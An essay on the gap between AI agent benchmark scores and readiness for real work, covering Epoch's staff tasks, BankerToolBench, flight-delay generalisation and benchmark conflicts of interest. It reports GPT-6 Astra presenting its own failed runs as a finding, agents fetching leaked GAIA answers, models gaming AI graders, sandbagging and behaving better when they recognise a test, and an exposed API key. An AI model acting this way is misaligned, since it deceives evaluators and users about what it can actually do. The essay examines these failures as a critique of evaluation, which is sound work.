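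Newer studies find a similar gap in other kinds of work. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it met all of them, and it would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work from a person.

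In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader that checked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion might have passed this work.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

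Investment bankers were just as strict with models from early 2026. BankerToolBench has 100 tasks that took bankers an average of five hours each, and the agent has to deliver files such as spreadsheets and presentations. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that the bankers would not have sent any of the outputs to a client without changes. They considered 13% usable after light edits and 27% unusable, and thought the rest needed moderate or major changes.

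The best model, GPT-5.4, passed the benchmark's own, lower threshold on 16% of tasks in a single run and on 13% in all three runs. So when it passed a task once, it would pass it twice more about 81% of the time. It was fairly consistent at producing drafts that still needed work, and a pass^3 score alone would not show that they did.

"Ready without any edits" is a demanding standard. Supervisors also send back people's first drafts, and without knowing how often they do, it is hard to judge how much of this shortfall is particular to AI. But the standard is right for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because nobody will be there to make the edits.

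### The same programs a year later

The flight-delay study's hidden test used flights from 2006, the same year as the flights on which the agents had tuned their programs. An airline would use such a program on future flights, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained all 464 scored programs from the second and third parts of the study and tested them on a million flights from 2007.

| | Hidden flights from 2006 | Flights from 2007 |
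|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting script | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Programs worse than the starting script, of 446 that followed the rules | 0 | 33 |
| Gap between the best and worst of the six agents' averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Typical standard deviation between runs | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three runs | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger GLM model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

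On the 2007 flights, the programs kept only a third of their gain. The starting script scored slightly better on those flights than on the 2006 ones, so the 2007 flights weren't simply harder to predict. Most of the improvement was specific to the year the agents had worked with, although Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't test why.

The ranking of programs also changed on the 2007 flights. Across the two sets of flights from 2006, a given agent's runs ranked in almost the same order, but between 2006 and 2007 the rank correlation was only 0.38. A team that ran an agent several times and kept the best program would have gained about a quarter as much as it expected. Hiding the test data prevented copying but did not show how long the improvement would last.

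Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing for a particular user. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compare two of the delivered programs, which had AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, using an imagined team that sees a million cases a month, including 10,000 (1%) that it needs to catch. If the team can review 100,000 cases, the higher-scoring program catches 3,714 of those 10,000 and the other catches 3,462. If it can review only 5,000, the higher-scoring program catches 562 and the other catches 603. AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but a team with limited staff can review only the cases ranked highest.

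### Mistakes that outlast the run

As the wrong-card bookings in HAL's records showed, an ordinary score doesn't separate harmless failures from costly ones, so the higher-scoring agent can be the worse choice. Suppose agent A succeeds 95% of the time and each of its failures costs $10. Agent B succeeds 97% of the time, and most of its failures also cost $10, but one run in 1,000 destroys records worth $100,000. A's failures cost an average of 50 cents a run, while B's cost about $100. B would still rank higher, and a 300-run test would have a 74% chance of missing the expensive failure.

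How much this matters depends on whether someone reviews the work. Princeton researchers suggest that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, but that 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent that handles customers or manages a database by itself.

In 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 exposed an OpenRouter key during its Agents on Rails test runs. The tests checked the web application, so the exposure did not affect whether a run passed. If an agent did the same on a company's server, the key might end up in a log that many employees or outside contractors could read.

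Developers can later turn such an event into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of how well the model understands users' intentions and limits its own actions. The evaluation is modelled on what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. A test like this can show whether a known problem has returned, but its designers first had to learn of the problem from an incident.

### When an agent recognises the test

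An agent may act differently if it recognises a benchmark. The agents that went straight to an online copy of GAIA's answers had very likely recognised the question as GAIA's. Recognition apparently changed their behaviour and probably raised their scores. But Princeton closed all its GAIA leaks in the same round of fixes, so its results can't separate the effect of recognising the test from that of having the answers available.

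An agent could recognize a test without a leak and put extra effort into what it expects a grader to check. In his post on GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. He also warns about sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. An agent might also follow rules more carefully during a test, which would make its violation rate on a scoreboard lower than in real work.

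To measure this, an operator could write two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and run both many times. If the agent does better or breaks fewer rules when the signs are present, its published score is a poor guide to ordinary use. The second version is hard to make convincing, since a capable model may detect that a company with only a dozen emails is invented.

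Researchers at Princeton recommend tests that change each time, for example by renaming data fields or reordering the responses from tools. Agents would have more trouble recognising these tasks from memory, though they might still work out that the situation was artificial.

### Which tasks and models get onto a board

Scoreboard operators need tasks they can grade. Naam argues that mechanical grading favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. METR's study, for example, could use only issues for which the maintainers had written tests, and METR warns that such issues may be more clearly defined than most. Selecting tasks this way probably raises scores.

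Task selection can also lower scores. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test meant to track progress at difficult work. But if operators keep removing tasks that agents can do, the average score will understate how much of a job is ready for automation.

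Readers also need to know whether a test works as intended. Epoch reviews other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to decide on four more.

Outside operators can test only the models they can access, and access can end suddenly. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government forced the company to withdraw it, according to Zvi. An operator who hadn't finished testing the model by then would have had to leave it out or publish incomplete results.

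Safety filters can also change which model does the work. When a filter stops Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 takes over, and Zapier labels the row accordingly. Customers may get the same combination, so the score can be realistic, but it doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Agents' Last Exam instead left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had helped Claude Fable 5.2, so Fable's score covered 113 tasks while GPT-6.2 Astra's covered all 122. Astra led by 5.5 points on partial credit. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have added only 3.7 points, too little to close the gap. A fairer comparison would still score both models on the same 113 tasks.

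Scoreboards go out of date quickly. On 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's capabilities index. Less than a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. Princeton's reliability tracker, which needs many runs of each task under several conditions, has no results for any of these four models. The most informative tests of reliability take longer and cost more, so their results are often the most out of date.

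The people who fund a test may have a stake in its results. Princeton received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks. Handshake AI, which helped create BankerToolBench, supplies experts who train and evaluate AI models. Mercor, a training-data company, built the office benchmark APEX-Agents. Geo News' *AI still unprepared to replace humans in office settings, study finds* (2026) reports that no model reached 25% on APEX-Agents in January, and that Mercor's chief executive blamed scattered and ambiguous information. Companies that sell expert help and training data benefit when models look promising but unfinished. That is a reason to check how they chose and graded the tasks, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

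Model developers have the opposite interest and choose which results to advertise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports results from outside boards alongside a 6.2-point gain on GDPval v2, the company's internal benchmark. Outsiders can rerun some of the public tests but can't check a score on tasks they haven't seen.

### What fixed tasks do well

A fixed set of tasks leaves out the client, the colleagues and last month's unfinished work, which makes the test less realistic but makes it possible to compare agents. If two agents get the same brief and the same files, a repeatable difference in their scores has far fewer possible explanations than a difference between two companies' experiences of using them.

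Progress on fixed tasks probably reflects progress on real work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of professional work: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes the Remote Labor Index as a set of paid freelance projects. Brand and Burnham expect scores on all three to rise as models become more useful, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

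METR's repository study supports part of this view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 38% of real issues averaging 1.3 hours, close to what its time horizon of about an hour on METR's prepared tasks would suggest. With the same kind of automatic grading, the real issues were not noticeably harder than the prepared tasks. The large gap appeared only when people judged whether the code was ready to use.

Broad indices, which combine many benchmarks, also tend to agree about the leading models. In *AI #195*, Zvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's. This is only somewhat reassuring, because both indices consist of prepared tasks and could miss the same things. Epoch's staff tasks are a better check. The two models that did best on them in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were also at or near the top of Epoch's index,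 though neither did any staff task well enough to take it over.

Records of how people use agents at work seem the obvious alternative to scoreboards. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show agents handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends predict. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied. Naam concludes that the forecasts are wrong and that real work is messier than the tests.

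Companies decide which data of this kind to release, and Naam notes that Anthropic has published nothing of comparable detail and quality. Employees also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they hand over harder jobs as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. If they keep the risky jobs for themselves, the rate will be higher than it would be across all their work. A company could avoid much of this by choosing jobs at random from its ordinary work, giving them to several agents and having staff grade the results without knowing who did the work.
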